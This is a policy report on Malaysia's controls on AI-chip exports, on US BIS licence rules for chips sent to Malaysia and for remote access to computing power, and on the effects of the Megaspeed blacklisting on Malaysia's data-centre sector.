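Tengku Zafrul said the Americans had asked for a way to know that servers arriving in Malaysia had reached the right place. The permit does not provide this, because it applies when servers leave. In December 2026 the government still lacked proper records of who was using the chips. The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reports that Washington had by then moved to impose its own licence requirements on advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

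### Has Malaysia listed the chips or used the rule?

Malaysia does not appear to have added the chips to the Strategic Items List. The latest amendment to the list that appears in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* took effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive. Malaysia still called the chips "unlisted" when it notified the World Trade Organization of the control on 17 July 2026, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

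Listing AI chips would remove the main doubt about the rule, because exporters of listed goods need a permit whatever they know about the buyer. It could also create a gap, because many listed electronics and computers qualify for the free-zone waiver, which does not help the forwarder in the first invented case. MITI would have to exclude AI chips from that waiver to keep the same control over goods passing through.

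A wider reform of the Act would make it easier to add items to the control list. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, a note on the consultation that closed in January 2025, describes a proposal to let MITI do this by announcement instead of an order in the official gazette. Other proposals would give enforcement powers to more agencies, including port authorities, and strengthen officers' powers to inspect goods and digital records. MITI had aimed to bring the changes into force on 1 January 2026. By November 2025, its slides gave the year as 2026 but left the date undecided, and MITI does not appear to have announced one since.

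MITI does not appear to have published how many forms it has received or how many permits it has granted or refused, and no prosecution under the directive has come to light. The 2010 bill required the controller to keep a register of permit holders that the public could inspect, subject to conditions, so some of this information may exist unpublished. The review of re-exports that Alhadjri and Zain reported in November 2026 may show whether companies have complied.

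### The trade agreement with the United States

In October 2025, three months after the directive, Malaysia and the United States reached a trade agreement that also dealt with export controls. USTR's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, says only that the two countries would cooperate on them, but the agreement itself seems to go further. Hector (2025), a blog post critical of the deal, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US".

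That would be a large change for Malaysia. The article was contentious enough that MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) includes a question about whether it undermined Malaysia's sovereignty. Tengku Zafrul defended a neighbouring clause, Article 5.1, which concerns joining US economic measures against other countries. According to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*, he said Malaysia would have to act only "if necessary" and in line with its own laws. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called Article 5.1 the most damaging clause in the agreement.

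Malaysia does not seem to treat Article 5.2 as a duty to enforce American rules. On 13 November 2026, more than a year after the deal, MITI was still saying that it did not enforce such controls. This is hard to reconcile with a binding promise to align with all of them. Either the promise is not in force or MITI reads it much more narrowly than the quoted words suggest, and it is unclear from the ministry's statement which is true.

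## What is at stake for Malaysia's data centres, and how has it answered the new US rules?

Data centres accounted for more than two-fifths of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026. Those that do AI work depend heavily on American chips, and since 19 November 2026 most companies have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia. The same rule restricts how much computing power data centres can rent to Chinese companies. Malaysia's government has told operators to comply, but says it cannot enforce the American rules without knowing who imports the chips.

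### How the sector grew

In 2021 Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment, 0.4 percent of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent of the total, according to Teoh. CNA reports that the country has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Projects are approved before they are built, so the approval figures are better evidence of what companies planned than of what they have built. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that of 117 approved projects, some are running and others are still under construction. The country has about 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, measured by the electrical power available to run the equipment.

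Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, has become Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hub, in large part because of its location. Singapore is short of land and power and largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, while Johor had room for them close to Singapore's customers and network connections.

US export law gave Chinese companies a further reason to use data centres abroad. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the branch receiving them is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and reaffirmed that view in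 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips for a Malaysian subsidiary could therefore rent time on chips owned by someone else.

People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so this estimate cannot be checked against official records. It also covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and, Teoh reports, limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer.

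A data centre's owner knows its tenants but may not know who is using their chips. The owner may provide only the building, power, cooling and network connections. A tenant such as Speedmatrix brings its own servers and can rent their computing power to other companies.

### What the US rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company that sells its AI servers to another Malaysian company now generally needs American permission.

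The US licence requirement excludes chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore keep equipping their Malaysian data centres without a licence for each shipment, but a Malaysian-owned competitor cannot.

A separate part of the rule covers remote access and applies to data centres in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to BIS, the exclusion for American companies does not cover this requirement. An American cloud company in Johor could therefore bring in chips freely for most customers but still need a licence to serve a large Chinese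 one. BIS will decide applications case by case. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

Chips already in Malaysia can also come under the remote-access control. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after its chips arrive, the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". An operator that has applied could still miss the deadline while waiting for BIS to issue the licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", which leaves operators with some uncertainty about past business.

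The American rule therefore covers most of what Malaysia's export permit leaves out: imports, local sales and remote use.

### How many chips count as "significant"?

BIS set the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 12,000,000, summed across all the chips that serve the restricted customers. Malaysia's directive uses the same score for individual chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold. Newer chips have higher scores, so fewer of them would be needed.

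A typical H100 server holds eight chips, so the threshold is about 95 servers. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, they would draw about one megawatt of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Small Chinese customers may stay below the threshold, but anyone renting enough chips to train a large AI model would probably exceed it.

If each of the 917 servers in the Singapore charges held eight H100s, their combined score would be nearly ten times the threshold. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published which chips the servers contained.

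Spreading a customer's work over several buildings may not keep an operator under the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked" data centres together if a network lets them share resources and operate as one. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Data centre operators that rent out only space and power may have to ask tenants about their own customers for the first time.

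### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, including goods much less sensitive than AI chips, and BIS will normally refuse. Liang (2026) notes in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the listing is not a complete ban but could make even spare parts hard to get.

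According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. The notice does not state that any diversion took place. US authorities have separately alleged that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and Singapore is still investigating it.

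The notice lists three companies under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. It also lists Megaspeed (Thailand) and three companies under Singapore: Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba has called its listing a mistake and said it will seek a legal remedy.

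MITI disputes the last of these, PT Megaspeed. The ministry said that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion were listed under Malaysia, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). It also reportedly had no record of PT Megaspeed operating or renting space in a Malaysian data centre. "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, but 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the notice, found that BIS gave PT Megaspeed the same Johor address as Speedmatrix.

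BIS and MITI probably differ because BIS went by the company's address and MITI went by where it was registered. If so, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) is probably wrong to describe all three as registered in Malaysia. The disagreement matters little in practice to data-centre operators, since MITI has advised them to avoid all seven companies.

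Megaspeed's blacklisting matters to the sector because the company is so large. Bloomberg, cited by Liang, found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, and described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It is unclear how much of that hardware is in Malaysia. According to the US Commerce and Justice departments, Nvidia had already put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, so the blacklisting may matter most for the servers Megaspeed already has.

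If Malaysian operators stop hosting Speedmatrix, its servers will have to sit idle or go somewhere else. Selling them to another company in Malaysia would generally require a US licence, and sending them abroad could require a Malaysian permit. Evicting the company could therefore lead it to move servers that both governments are trying to trace.

### The early cost

YTL Power runs the data-centre business of YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate and one of Nvidia's cloud partners. It lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November, as investors tried to judge how much of that business came from Megaspeed. An unnamed analyst told Teoh that if the share was substantial, YTL might have trouble enforcing contracts and finding replacement customers. The fall came before BIS issued its rule or blacklisted Megaspeed, so it reflects investors' worries about one possible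 customer and about the controls they expected.

The evidence on financing is weaker. Teoh cites unnamed banking executives who said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled, and who expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One executive was involved in the stalled deals, and so had direct knowledge of the problem but also a stake in the outcome. This executive said operators still reported more demand than they could meet, but that "if the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. No bank or regulator appears to have published figures confirming the estimate.

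The rule has since settled some of the lenders' questions, but they still cannot tell from it whether BIS will license a particular project. American-owned data centres face the least risk, because they can still get chips without a licence under the five-country requirement. Malaysian companies face more risk, especially those that borrowed to build for Chinese customers. CNA reports that analysts expect closer scrutiny of AI chips to slow the sector's growth.

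### What Malaysia told its data centres

Malaysia began considering its own controls before the US rule appeared. On 12 November Johari said the government was weighing a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. According to AsiaOne, companies applying to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they would bring in. Johari said Malaysia needed to ensure that chips under US restrictions entered the country for domestic use, not re-export.

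Those disclosures would give the government a record of planned chip imports, which it does not have now. As Johari described them, they would not identify the customers using the chips. It is also unclear whether they would apply to the 117 projects already approved. The government does not appear to have published a bill, so the final law could go further.

On 18 November Johari said Malaysia was asking US officials to clarify the new licensing requirements and the restrictions on providing data-centre services to third parties. He said the government would notify all 117 projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, and that operators buying American GPUs had to comply with US rules.

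MITI responded more quickly to the blacklisting. The day after BIS acted, the ministry said the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which promotes and approves investment, would contact every data-centre operator in the country. Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reports that the authority would advise operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies.

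The News International describes this as an order, but Faisal's word, "advising", fits better with MITI's refusal to enforce unilateral foreign controls. The ministry does not appear to have cited a Malaysian law that would punish an operator for ignoring the advice. Operators still have a strong commercial reason to follow it, because BIS treats any transaction with a blacklisted company as a warning sign, and a data centre that loses access to American chips may have little to sell.

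### Who knows where the chips are?

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He questioned how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International reports that Malaysia would use the names to track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody was sending the chips on to restricted markets.

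US officials have good reason to want checks before chips reach Malaysia, since neither Malaysia nor Singapore has publicly established where the servers in the Singapore case ended up. Requiring a licence before shipment lets them examine a buyer while they can still refuse the sale.

The US is also concerned about chips that never leave Malaysia. BIS argues that companies could rent computing power to train AI models that support military and intelligence work, including cyberattacks and weapons development. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But US export controls did not generally prohibit such rentals before this rule, so the presence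 of Chinese customers in Malaysian data centres does not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

Malaysia's objection is also reasonable. Nvidia and the server makers have sales records, and BIS will now receive licence applications for many of the chips going to Malaysia. Malaysian officials may see none of this information unless Washington or the companies share it. BIS has warned that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, including through import restrictions and further limits on chips. It could therefore penalise Malaysia for failing to stop companies whose names the United States had not shared with it.

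But Malaysia could collect some of this information itself. Customs declarations should identify whoever imported a shipment, even if they do not show which chips were inside. The government could also require importers to register advanced AI chips when they arrive.

An American list would have limits too. It would presumably rely on what buyers had told their suppliers, and Singapore's prosecutors allege that buyers lied to suppliers. It would also name importers rather than the companies renting computing power from them. If Speedmatrix were listed, Malaysian officials would still need its customer records to find out who had used its servers.

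### Chinese investment

On the same day that Johari asked for the names, Prime Minister Anwar said his government would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips in Malaysia. The News International reports that he also promised to enforce export laws to protect Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States, which the newspaper values at RM233 billion.

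These positions are compatible with the current BIS rule, which restricts the supply and use of American chips but does not prohibit Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in Johor, but equipping it with advanced Nvidia chips requires a BIS licence. Renting the chips from a neighbouring Malaysian data centre now requires one too if the amount exceeds the threshold. Anwar therefore cannot offer Chinese investors the American chips that many of Malaysia's data centres were planning to use.
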